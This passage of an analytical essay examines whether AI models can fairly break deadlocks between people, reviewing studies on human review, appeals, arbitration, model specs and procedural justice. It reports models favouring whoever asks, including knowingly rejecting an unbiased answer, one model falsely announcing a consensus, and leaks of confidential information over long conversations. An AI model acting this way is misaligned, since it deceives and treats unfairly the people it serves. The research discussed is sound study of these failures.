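Legal tests do not easily catch this. European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to certain important decisions "based solely on automated processing". But as Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out, the law offers no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review. Huq cites a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a computer's risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. A judge who always follows the score could comply by mentioning another factor as well.

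Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. This may be partly because reviewers cannot follow how the system reached its answer. Danaher notes that some systems rely on factors too complex for humans to understand, so a reviewer can overrule them but has no good basis for doing so. The doctors who dismissed some of an AI system's correct warnings about breast cancer had a similar difficulty.

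The American Arbitration Association does not show AI drafts to the parties, so it is hard to find out how often arbitrators change them. The rate is better known for Polish job centres, which used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule the software but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They were checking a category rather than a page of legal reasoning, so the figure is only a rough guide to what arbitrators would do.

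A low rate of changes doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one draft in a hundred is wrong and the reviewer corrects it, she has done her job. If ten are wrong and she changes one, she has let at least nine through. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how many drafts were wrong, and in an interest split there may be no agreed way to count them.

An institution could still test its reviewers by giving them practice cases with deliberate faults, such as an invented ruling or a missing document, and counting how many they notice. It could also require arbitrators to write down a provisional decision before they see the AI system's draft. This would use some of the time the system saves, but it would make arbitrators work through the case, which is what the Quebec Superior Court found missing.

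Without such measures, the accountant's signature mainly gives Rosa somebody to blame. Blame has some value if it makes the accountant more careful next time. But if she had no realistic chance of spotting the mistake, it is unfair and won't improve the next decision.

### A second look

Perhaps the loser's ability to get a decision changed matters more than who drafts it. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls for a "credible second look" at decisions made by AI systems. People should be able to challenge decisions easily, somebody impartial should review each challenge, and a successful challenge should correct the outcome and, if necessary, the rule that produced it. Lazar likewise says that being able to contest decisions is one of the conditions for using power legitimately.

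Under this approach, the assistant could choose the shop, and Rosa could take its answer to the accountant if she thought it had misread a letter. The accountant would probably check that letter more carefully than if she had to sign every decision the assistant made, because Rosa would tell her exactly what was wrong. People would spend their effort on the cases where somebody has found a reason to complain.

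An appeal could also prolong the deadlock. Whoever loses has a reason to appeal, and if the accountant starts again from the beginning, she becomes the real tie-breaker and the assistant's ruling only delays her decision. The landlords want an answer by Friday. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* adds that appeals can increase the number of errors. If wealthy parents are the ones who complain about their children's low grades, human reviewers may raise grades that were correct. Something similar could happen in the bakery if Rosa enjoys arguing and Piet hates it.

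The partners could reduce both problems by limiting appeals to specific faults, such as a document the assistant ignored, a false statement of fact, or a decision on something they had not asked about. They would also need a short deadline for appeals. Rosa could then get a factual mistake corrected, but she could not reopen the whole question just because she preferred Mill Street.

Letting people appeal a decision does not give anyone the right to make it. Abiri makes this point about the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions by Meta, Facebook's owner, about what people may post. Such a body can make Meta's use of its power more legitimate, but it does not justify Meta having so much power over public debate. Similarly, if Piet never agreed to let the assistant choose a lease, offering him an appeal afterwards does not bind him to its choice.

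Appeals about single decisions will also miss some faults. If the assistant tends to side with whoever writes the longer messages, each ruling may look reasonable by itself, and the accountant could detect the pattern only by comparing many rulings. Psyche therefore recommends reviewing a system's overall performance as well as individual complaints. Two bakers have too few deadlocks for such a review, but a developer could run thousands of invented disputes through the assistant, change only the messages' length, and see how often the winner changes.

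## What an AI does with the discretion it is given

Suppose Rosa and Piet sign a note that lets the assistant choose the shop in any way it finds reasonable, and both promise to obey. Given their ratings, the sum rule still selects Mill Street, the Nash product rule Canal Street and the worst-off rule Station Road, so Rosa and Piet are also letting the assistant choose the rule. If every competent assistant would use that freedom in the same way, the result would be almost as predictable as if they had agreed to a published formula. Otherwise, it may depend on which assistant they use.

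### Who gets to choose the rule

Du tested this in August 2026 with 2,000 pairs of people, each pair choosing one of five options. Half the pairs were invented, with random ratings from 0 to 10. Each of the other pairs was two users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, who had rated the same five films. The sum rule and the worst-off rule picked different options for 1,200 pairs, and the other 800 served as controls.

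Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, answered every case under three conditions and gave 18,000 answers in total. In one condition, the user asked for a joint recommendation without saying how to reach it. In another, the user kept control of the method and told the model to check back if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the last, the user let the model choose a reasonable approach and asked it to explain briefly.

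GPT recommended a single option in 93.3 per cent of the conflict cases when the user had not mentioned the method, Qwen in 96.1 per cent and Claude in 97.9 per cent. The models recommended a single option every time the user delegated the choice, but in only one of 3,600 answers when the user kept control.

With the user in control, the models almost always set out which option each approach would favour and asked which to use. People who want a fixed rule would hope for this, and it took only a short instruction. When both people had the same favourite, GPT still recommended it every time, Claude 98.5 per cent of the time and Qwen 82.8 per cent. When their favourites differed but both approaches favoured the same option, Claude made a recommendation in 65.3 per cent of cases, Qwen in 20.3 per cent and GPT in 1 per cent. GPT's caution is defensible, since some other reasonable approach might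 favour a different option.

The results without any instruction probably matter more in everyday use, because two flatmates who ask where to eat are unlikely to say who may choose the aggregation rule. The assistant will usually just name a restaurant, and they may not notice that it has also decided whose disappointment counts for more.

Checking back with the user can give that person the casting vote. The example Du prints labels the two people "You" and "Other", which suggests that only one of them is asking. If Rosa is typing and the assistant asks her which rule to use, she can choose the sum rule and get Mill Street. To avoid this, the assistant has to ask both partners.

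### The same permission, different winners

The models differed in how they used their discretion. The table shows how often each one picked the sum rule's winner in the conflict cases, as a percentage of the answers that recommended an option. Nearly all the other answers picked the worst-off rule's winner.

| Model | Invented ratings, method unstated | Invented ratings, delegated | Film ratings, method unstated | Film ratings, delegated |
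|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

In the printed example, one person rates the five options 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the other rates them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. The third option has the highest total, 10, but one person rates it only 1. Both people rate the fourth option 4. When allowed to choose a reasonable approach, GPT and Qwen picked the third option and Claude picked the fourth.

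Permission also changed the models' choices in different directions. Claude and Qwen moved towards the sum rule with both kinds of ratings, while GPT moved away from it with the invented ratings and showed no reliable change with the film ratings. Some of these changes may come from the request for an explanation, which only the delegated condition included.

All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which one to use, so a lack of skill can't explain the differences. Rosa and Piet could therefore avoid much of the problem by naming a rule in their note, if they could agree on one.

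When Du sent 250 conflict cases twice in identical words, GPT changed its choice in 8 per cent of cases, Qwen in 10 per cent and Claude in 20.4 per cent. Tossing a coin between the two winners would have changed the choice about half the time, so the models were not picking at random. But a loser who knows that the answer changes in one case out of five has good reason to ask again. Presenting the same numbers as a choice of restaurants or trips raised the rate to between 14 and 18 per cent for GPT and Qwen, but hardly changed it for Claude.

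The percentages don't show which rule a model followed. In the printed example, the fourth option also has the highest product, 16, so Claude's choice fits the Nash product rule too. Claude gave the lower rating as its reason, but Du cites earlier work in which models' explanations of group recommendations did not clearly match their choices.

The test was also simpler than most real deadlocks. It gave the models numbers on a shared scale and a single message, and the film ratings came from people who had never tried to choose a film together. Rosa and Piet would argue in words over several evenings, which would probably leave an assistant more room for judgement. Newer models will produce different percentages. The study is still good evidence that permission to decide doesn't determine the result, because the models differed even on a simple task they could all do perfectly.

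### Three wins or fourteen

Human arbitrators with the same file can disagree too, which is why companies put so much effort into choosing them. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, by Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, describes an experiment that gives companies a similar reason to argue over which model to use. The experiment used 99 customer disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, about problems such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. Lemon sends some of its disputes to Kleros, an online service that draws panels of jurors at random from a community of volunteers. The models received the same decision rules as the human jurors.

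ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 of the 99 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' results, and the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 5. The two Claude versions disagreed in 11 cases, and in 10 of those Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer and Opus 4.8 for the company.

The answer changed in 11 of 99 cases, which is about the rate Du found by asking the same model the same question twice. The article reports no second run of Opus 4.7, so the number of changes alone is weak evidence. Their direction is better evidence, because ten of the eleven favoured the same side. If the changes were random, with each equally likely to help the customer or the company, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1 per cent of the time.

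The models' reasons also suggest a real difference. One customer disputed a payment of about 60 dollars on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon had no authentication records linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 took this as strong evidence of fraud. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim. This was a fact split, since either the customer made the payment or someone else did. But the evidence was thin, so the result depended on who should lose when neither side can prove much, and the two versions disagreed about that under the same instructions.

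Nobody established the right answer in these cases, so ChatGPT's three customer wins could be more accurate than Claude's fourteen. The article's writers also have a commercial interest. Ast founded Kleros and runs it, George directs its research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. Kleros relies on panels of randomly drawn jurors, and the article recommends panels as a remedy. But the experiment's data are public, so others can check the counts.

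If the same rates held for 1,000 complaints, the company would lose about 30 under ChatGPT 5.5 and about 140 under Opus 4.7, so it would have an obvious reason to name ChatGPT in its terms of service. Rosa and Piet could also deadlock over which model should break the tie. If both had seen Du's results for invented ratings, she would suggest Qwen and he would suggest Claude.

### Disclosure, approved lists and panels

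Wolters Kluwer's article proposes remedies modelled on human arbitration, none of which the experiment tested. One is to record the model and its version in every case, so that a party can object to a model with a known leaning. This would at least expose an unannounced change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. But the name doesn't help a party who doesn't know how that model tends to decide. The company can find out by running its old disputes through every model on the market, which the customer can't do. Disclosure would be much more useful if it included test results on similar disputes and the exact instructions the model received, since even changing the setting from abstract options to restaurants affected some choices in Du's study.

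An institution could also test models and publish a list of approved ones. This would exclude the most lopsided models, but a company free to choose from the list would still pick whichever suited it best. The institution could prevent this by drawing a model at random, or by letting each side strike some models from the list, as arbitration bodies already do with human arbitrators. It would also have to test every new version before adding it, because Opus 4.7's fourteen customer wins would have been a poor guide to Opus 4.8.

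The third proposal is to use a panel of several models, perhaps dozens, since models cost much less than human arbitrators. A panel works well when the models' biases differ. If one model is too easily impressed by long letters and another by short ones, their mistakes will tend to cancel out.

A majority vote can strengthen a leaning that all the models share rather than cancel it, and the effect grows with the size of the panel. Suppose each model sides with the company in 60 per cent of evenly balanced disputes, independently of the others. A panel of 11 would side with the company in about 75 per cent of those disputes, and a panel of 101 in about 98 per cent.

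Both versions of Claude sided with the customer in the same four Kleros cases. If those two models and ChatGPT 5.5 had decided by majority vote, the customer would have won those four, plus any of ChatGPT's three customer wins that exactly one version of Claude supported. The total would be between four and seven wins out of 99, at most half as many as under Opus 4.7 alone. A panel with two versions of one model is less varied than the kind the article describes, and the company may have deserved to win nearly all of these cases. But all three models mostly favoured the company, so we can't assume that combining them would remove a bias.

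Ast and his colleagues compare a large panel to the popular courts of ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens chosen by lot heard a case. Random selection makes a panel harder to rig, but it can't correct a bias shared by the whole pool.

In an interest split, a panel's members may in effect be voting on which rule to apply. In Du's printed example, GPT and Qwen would outvote Claude, and the option with the highest total would win. If Qwen were replaced by a model that, like Claude, favoured the worst-off rule, the other option would win. Whoever chooses the panel can therefore influence both the rule and the result.

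### The person who tells the story

Many models may lean towards the person asking. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, studied this in GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They compared each model's answers with and without certain facts, such as which position the user held. Both models were biased, largely in the user's favour.

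Telling a model to be fair did not reliably help. The clearest figures come from a related test on race and gender, which used 65 decisions such as whether to approve a loan. GPT-4.1's answers differed from those it gave without this information by an average of 3.85 on a scale based on the odds of answering yes. When Christian and Mazor told it to answer as if it did not know the person's race or gender, the difference grew to 9.24. The model evidently could not predict how it would have answered without the information.

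A simpler remedy worked much better. The researchers removed the biasing facts from the request, gave it to a fresh copy of the model and showed the copy's answer to the original. This greatly reduced favouritism towards the user. In a minority of cases the original rejected the copy's answer and still favoured the user, which the researchers describe as knowing bias. Both models are old and current ones may behave better, but Rosa and Piet can take the same precaution with little effort. They could call themselves Partner A and Partner B, hide who is asking, and give the file to a copy that has not been given their post.

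If Rosa has written the whole account, it can still favor her even with the names hidden. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examines how language models interpret ambiguous social situations. In stories about teachers and students or about workplaces, models often supported the user when the account was in the first person, and more often gave a detached reading or reversed the blame when it was in the third person. The paper suggests that models may be switching between supporting the speaker and making excuses for the person with more power. The pattern may be weaker between business partners, since they are equals, but an assistant that hears only "my partner won't listen to me about the lease" is still working from one side's interpretation.

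Numerical ratings may reduce this kind of favouritism. In Du's printed example, GPT and Qwen chose the option that "You" had rated 1 and "Other" had rated 9. One example can't establish this, but it suggests that Rosa and Piet should each submit their own ratings and their own statement, with the same word limit.

### Obeying a ranking

The model might be more predictable if told whose wishes come first. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on tasks of this kind with the Muses-Bench benchmark. In one task, a chief executive tells the AI agent to halt a project and draft an announcement, while an engineer tells it to continue the project and post updates on a personal blog. Each person has an authority level from 1 to 10. The model must list the instructions it accepts, and loses marks for accepting the wrong ones or refusing the right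 ones.

The best models did this very well. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9. But progress between GPT versions was uneven. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 only 57.1 and GPT-5.4 74.4, before GPT-5.6 Sol passed them all. A group that relied on GPT-5.1 to respect its ranking could have found the model much worse at it after updating to GPT-5.2.

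The models also carried out instructions less accurately when people disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 per cent when the users' requests were compatible to 86.8 per cent when they conflicted, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that models without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour assertive wording or whichever role speaks most often.

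In another task, the models had to schedule a meeting that all required participants could attend, while giving every participant equal weight. The most successful model, GLM-5.3, reached a valid agreement in 80.1 per cent of cases. Llama 3 70B, an older model, once announced a consensus even though a participant had explicitly reported a conflict. A third task tested whether models kept information from people who were not allowed to see it. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation, which is a concern for anyone who wants to confide in an assistant that also talks to the other side.

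These results measure how well models obey priorities that somebody else has set. Yang and colleagues state that they did not test how a model should combine preferences in general. A model could score 100 and still have no way to choose for Rosa and Piet, who hold the same rank. The researchers also don't recommend ranking people by seniority. They write that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy based on things like ownership, delegation or consent.

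### What developers tell their models

AI developers publish documents describing how their models should treat the people who instruct them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions from OpenAI first, then those from the developer of an app, then those from the app's users. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the one in the later message replaces the earlier one.

That makes sense when one person changes their mind. Applied literally to two people, it would give Piet the shop he wants if he typed "Station Road" after Rosa typed "Mill Street", until Rosa typed "Mill Street" again. OpenAI probably does not intend this, because it also tells its models to look for the purpose behind instructions, detect conflicts and ask questions when someone's intent is unclear. The models should be especially careful before costly or irreversible steps, and signing a ten-year lease would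 surely count as one.

The same document requires an AI agent to stay within a scope of action agreed with the user, which only the "original user or developer" can change. If Rosa set up the task, she might control its limits even after Piet joined. This rule favours the first person to speak, unlike the rule about later messages, which favours the last. Both rules are reasonable for a single user but are a poor basis for deciding between two.

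OpenAI has updated the document since then. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the December 2025 changes mainly concerned teenagers, and the August 2026 changes covered teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do. The summaries mention no change to how models should handle conflicts between users.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company writes such rules because greater intelligence does not determine which trade-offs a model should make between values, and because published rules let people predict and criticise the model's behaviour. These are good reasons to publish a rule about deadlocks between users as well.

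Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists three kinds of principals that Claude acts for: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users. Claude generally trusts Anthropic most and users least, though the order is not strict and operators can't override some of the protections users are entitled to. Operators can adjust what users may do, so the operator of an app for business partners could presumably tell Claude to act on a lease only with both partners' approval.

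Whether Piet counts as a user could matter a great deal. He and Rosa are both principals if they share the conversation, but he is not one if she consults Claude alone. In that case, Claude should still be honest and considerate towards him, but it would not represent his interests in a negotiation. Rosa could therefore ask for a ruling and get help from something closer to her own adviser, without either partner intending it.

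Anthropic relies less on fixed rules than OpenAI does. Claude's constitution asks Claude to find the response that "correctly weighs and addresses the needs of those it is helping", but Rosa and Piet disagree about what the correct weights are. The constitution also gives reasons to prefer clear rules in some situations, including when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. A deadlock fits that description fairly well, since each side gains if it can sway the tie-breaker. Anthropic's reasoning therefore seems to support a clear rule here, even though Anthropic generally prefers judgement.

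### An experiment with the names swapped

Researchers could test whether giving an AI system permission to make a decision also determines how it will decide. They would need several hundred deadlocks, including real ones, with a statement from each side in its own words. They would give current models from several developers the same permission to choose. Each model would decide every case several times, then again with the names swapped, the statements in the opposite order and the other person asking. The researchers would repeat the test whenever a developer released a new version.

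If the models nearly always chose the same option, delegation would settle the method in practice. Rosa and Piet could study the results and know roughly what they were agreeing to, although the models might all be applying a rule that the partners would reject. If the choices varied from model to model, the partners would have to agree on a model or name a rule. If swapping the names or the person asking changed the winner, neither partner should accept the ruling. The same data would show whether the models tended to make the same mistake, and so whether a panel of models would help.

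Human arbitrators should decide the same cases for comparison. If experienced arbitrators disagree with one another as often as the models do, inconsistency is an objection to giving anyone discretion, not just AI systems. The case for a fixed rule would then be just as strong when a person breaks the deadlock, as Rosa and Piet's accountant would.

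## Whether the losing side accepts the result

Rosa and Piet both promised to sign whichever lease the assistant named, and it named Mill Street. Piet, who lost, signs, but he can still spend ten years in the small kitchen resenting the decision, reopen the argument whenever takings fall, or look for someone to buy his half. Being bound by his promise doesn't make him a willing partner. So the bakery needs a tie-breaker that has the right to decide and whose decisions the loser can live with.

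### Losing after a hearing

Psychologists study this as procedural justice, which is how fair people think a decision-making process is, as distinct from how fair the result is. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker started the field in the 1970s. Using mock disputes, they compared two kinds of procedure, one in which each side presented its own evidence and one in which the judge investigated. People generally found the first kind fairer, whether they won or lost.

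Thibaut and Walker explained this by separating two kinds of control. Process control is influence over what the decider hears, such as which letters the assistant reads and how Piet presents his case. Decision control is the power to determine or change the result. In mediation the parties keep both. In arbitration they give up decision control but can still have much of the process control, and Thibaut and Walker thought this was usually the best arrangement for conflicts of interest. For disputes about what is true, they preferred to let a neutral third party control the evidence too, since each side has a reason to hide evidence that hurts its case. An AI system that checks a footfall estimate could therefore gather its own data, while one that chooses between Rosa's walk and Piet's kitchen should let the partners make their own cases.

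The first explanation of why people want process control was that it helps them win. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence for a second: being heard shows people that the decider recognises their standing. Voice, the chance to express a view, raises ratings of fairness even when people get it only after the decision is final. The psychologist Tom Tyler added that people care whether the authority is neutral, seems to mean well and treats them with respect. In the 1980s he interviewed more than 1,500 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts. Those who thought the authorities had treated them fairly had a higher opinion of those authorities, independently of whether they had got what they wanted.

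An assistant can give both partners plenty of voice because it has time to hear them out. It is less clear whether it can show them respect. Piet may feel that a careful summary of his argument shows respect, or he may think it shows him no particular respect because the program produces such summaries for everybody.

### Sharing out chores and snacks

In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) compared an algorithm's decisions with a group's own. They used Spliddit, a free website that divides rent, chores or goods by formulas with mathematically proven fairness properties. In their first study, 55 people in groups of two to five used the site. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, 30 per cent rated their own result 4 or lower, and 36 per cent rated the group's result that low.

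In the second study, groups had to divide up jobs in a laboratory kitchen, such as washing dishes and mopping the floor, and then do them. Fifty people entered their preferences into Spliddit, while 53 talked it over for up to ten minutes. Those who talked rated the fairness of their own share at 6 on average, against 4.76 for those who used Spliddit. The gap was wider when people rated the result for the whole group.

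Interviews suggested why. People who had volunteered for a job felt they had nobody else to blame for it, and about a quarter of those in the discussion groups made concessions to the others. Spliddit could not take into account that somebody was happy to do the dishes as a favour. But while people who usually lead discussions thought the division reached by discussion was noticeably fairer to the group than the algorithm's, people with little influence in groups rated the two about the same.

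This comparison is less discouraging for a deadlock than it looks, because it set the algorithm against a successful discussion among strangers about an hour's chores, whereas Rosa and Piet have already spent three evenings failing to agree. Lee and Baykal also did not test a human decider. Even in their first study, about a quarter of the participants valued the website as a go-between that spared them an awkward conversation, which may be closer to what two tired partners want.

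Lee and colleagues then tried to make the algorithm's decisions more acceptable. In 23 groups, 71 people used Spliddit to share out snacks and drinks that they could take home. They first saw only the result, then an explanation of the method and a table of everyone's preferences. Finally, each person could try out changes on screen before the group discussed the result and, if it wished, changed it. Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7 after each stage. The table gives averages for all 71 people, which combine the separate figures Lee and colleagues report for those who were satisfied at the start and those who were not.

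| Stage | Fairness of own share | Fairness of the group's result |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| After the explanation | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| After the chance to change it | 6.0 | 5.9 |

The explanation did little on average because it had opposite effects on different people. Some stopped feeling sorry for a neighbour when they learned that he wanted exactly what he got, while others stopped being content when they saw that someone else had done much better. Spliddit's formula for goods maximises the product of everyone's gains, as the Nash product rule does. One participant realised from the explanation that he would have preferred a more equal division. Publishing a rule lets people check it, but some will find that they disagree with it.

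Ratings rose when groups could change the result, even though only 22 per cent of them did. Several people had looked for a better division and found none. "There's not a better way to arrange it," one concluded. But the stages always came in the same order, and the last one gave groups both the chance to change the result and their first real conversation, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

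Rosa and Piet could copy part of this arrangement. The assistant's choice would stand unless both agreed on something else by Friday. Piet couldn't overturn the ruling alone, but he could look for a better plan to put to Rosa, and he might either find one or satisfy himself that there wasn't one. But the assistant's numbers could discourage them from agreeing on a change. In one of the snack groups, a man wanted to give his only item to someone who valued it more, and both were happy with the swap. Another member pointed out how far it would lower the giver's score, and the group dropped the idea.

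### Choosing a machine, then grumbling about it

People can judge a decider differently before and after they know the result. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) asked 118 people to imagine applying for a job. They thought an AI system would be more impartial than a human manager, with an average rating of 4.2 on a scale from −10 (the human) to +10 (the AI). Yet 76.7 per cent wanted the human to decide. They also thought the human would give them a better chance. One explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

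In a second study, 369 people chose between an impartial computer program and a human known to be prejudiced, for decisions such as university admissions and loans. When the prejudices favoured them, 63 per cent chose the human, compared with 19 per cent when the prejudices worked against them. When they didn't know which way the prejudices went, 63 per cent chose the program. A third study, with 318 people, varied how respected the imagined applicants were in their trade. Of those who were looked down on, 41.4 per cent chose an AI interviewer over a manager, compared with 19.3 per cent of those who were respected. Most of those who were looked down on therefore still preferred the manager.

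Many participants seem to have wanted whichever decider would favour them. If the partners' accountant plays tennis with Rosa, Rosa will probably nominate the accountant and Piet will probably nominate the machine. They are most likely to agree on the machine if both suspect the accountant is biased but neither can guess in whose favour.

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) reports an online experiment with 362 participants. Most of them earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (a counting task) and talent (a puzzle). A third party then made a binding decision about how to redistribute the tokens between two of them. When the pair could choose the third party, about 63 per cent of choices were for an algorithm over a human. The proportion hardly changed when the human could see whether a player shared their taste in paintings, and so might favour that player.

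Opinions changed after the decisions, and people were slightly more satisfied with those made by humans. Across all versions of the experiment, fairness ratings for humans and the algorithm did not clearly differ, but where people could choose their decider and might experience both, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale. What the decider did mattered far more than whether it was a human or the algorithm. Losing tokens lowered the fairness rating by about 0.7 points. A decision that followed no recognisable principle, such as sharing out what someone had earned by effort but not what they had won by luck, lowered it by about 1.4 points.

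Participants were fairly tolerant of principles they didn't share, as long as the decider applied one consistently. The algorithm followed no single principle in 12 per cent of its decisions, compared with 5 per cent for the humans. It drew lots separately for each kind of token, using odds from a survey of 506 people, so it sometimes mixed principles by accident. A tie-breaker that applied one rule throughout would avoid this, which is one reason to prefer a fixed, published rule.

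People were no happier with the result when they were allowed to choose a decider, or when they got the decider they had chosen. This doesn't count against the consent view, which doesn't depend on agreement making losing pleasant.

### One turn in ten

The loser may also change how they feel about the winner. Claure, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, had 232 people play a version of the block-stacking game Tetris in pairs. Only one partner could place each block, and an "allocator" decided whose turn it was. The researchers told some pairs that the allocator was a person and others that it was an AI system, but it was always the same simple program, which split the turns either equally or nine to one.

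| Average rating | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 90% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the other player (1 to 7) | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Closeness to the allocator (1 to 7) | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Fairness of the share (1 to 5) | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Fairness of the procedure (1 to 5) | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Players who got few turns felt more distant from their partner, although the partner had done nothing to cause it. They didn't rate their partner as any less warm or friendly, so "resentment" would be too strong a word. Whether they thought a person or an AI system had allocated the turns made no clear difference to how distant they felt. The allocator's supposed identity did affect how dominant the favoured players thought their partner was, but the paper is inconsistent about which identity made the partner seem more dominant.

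The players were strangers who played for a few minutes, and neither could argue for more turns. Still, the result is evidence against the common hope that the loser will blame a machine tie-breaker rather than the partner. Letting an assistant decide may not keep Piet from feeling less close to Rosa if he loses the lease.

### After the new models

All these experiments predate current AI models. Spliddit is a set of formulas, the Tetris allocator was a short program, and Claudy and colleagues described an AI system in a paragraph. An assistant can now discuss Piet's kitchen with him for an hour and answer his objections, which none of these could do. Such a conversation might make a ruling easier for him to accept, or harder if he leaves it believing that he has won the argument.

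Recent surveys find lukewarm attitudes. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), people rated the fairness of AI recommendations at 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 5, just below the midpoint, and gave 3.28 to the statement that the benefits of AI in legal mediation outweigh the risks. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study in which people generally preferred human judges to AI ones. Racial and ethnic minorities were more open to AI judges than the majority was, which fits the finding that people turn to machines when they expect a human to be biased against them.

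*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* reports two experiments on disagreements between deciders that are a little closer to this question. Participants considered an employee who refused to help a selfish colleague, and most were reluctant to call the refusal either right or wrong. In the first experiment, they then saw one manager's verdict and accepted it about equally whether the manager was a human or an AI system. In the second, they saw opposing verdicts from a human and an AI system. They preferred the AI system's verdict when it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it, but had no preference when the verdicts were reversed. The researchers suggest that a human who approves may seem to endorse revenge, while an AI system seems only to be applying a rule, but they did not test this. If they are right, an AI system could have an advantage in delivering some verdicts but not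 others.

People can also like an AI system's advice without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment with 572 people, participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI system's advice to the human's, but neither changed how they divided the money. They were free to ignore the advice, so the result may not predict how people treat a ruling. It still suggests caution about studies that measure acceptance only by asking for ratings.

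In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), human sellers argued with a buyer played by a language model. They had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator, and the mediators could only guide the parties towards a voluntary agreement. None of these studies compares an AI tie-breaker with a person or a coin toss in a real deadlock between people.

### Losing a vote that nobody held

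Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested whether AI could increase it. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic applicants over foreign ones. Each person then saw three decisions, presented as majority votes, that all went against them.

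The researchers varied two things. About half the participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI interviewer about their lives and views. About half, chosen independently of the first group, saw an interactive map of other participants, placed according to how strongly an AI model predicted each would support the proposal. Viewers could click on people to read about them and hear clips of their interviews. On average, they visited four people and listened for six minutes.

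The map had the larger effect. It raised people's trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary between people) and their understanding of how it was made by 0.77. They also saw the other participants as more rational and more worthy of respect. Willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, a result that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The map did not measurably change people's support for the policies, their curiosity about the other participants or their willingness to engage with them.

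The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but on its own it did not significantly raise trust. It also seems to have weakened the map's effect on trust, which was about 0.18 for people who had done the interview and 0.71 for those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given 45 minutes felt more invested and took defeat harder. If so, giving people a say can backfire when they expect it to change the result. An assistant that interviewed Piet at length about his kitchen and then chose Mill Street might leave him angrier than one that had asked for only a paragraph.

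AI helped to present these decisions but did not make them. In follow-up interviews, participants were happy for AI to collect and summarise opinions, but not to have the final say, especially when much was at stake. The losers in the experiment also had a reason for the result that no tie-breaker can give, since most people wanted the other option. One participant rejected even that reason, complaining that "because the majority" had supported a policy did not explain its merits. Rosa and Piet have the same number of votes, so the assistant has to offer Piet a different reason.

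There had been no majority either. The researchers told each participant that the result they opposed had won, and chose the people on the map to match. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a map of people mostly against it, while opponents saw one of people mostly in favour. This was a reasonable way to study defeat without waiting for it to happen, but it means the map increased people's trust in results that nobody had voted for.

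### A machine, a person and a coin

Rosa and Piet would learn more from an experiment with pairs or small committees that have a real deadlock over something they care about, such as how to spend a shared prize or which project to work on for a month. Each group would first try to settle it themselves, and only the groups that failed would continue. A current AI model and a trained person would then each choose an option, another choice would be made by coin toss, and the researchers would draw lots to decide which choice counted.

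People who lose under different tie-breakers might lose different things. To control for this, the researchers could compare the machine and the person only in cases where both chose the same option, and do the same for the coin. Piet would then lose the same thing whichever of them decided. The researchers should also vary whether the parties can state their case and whether they receive reasons. Otherwise the researchers might mistake a dislike of unexplained decisions for a dislike of coins.

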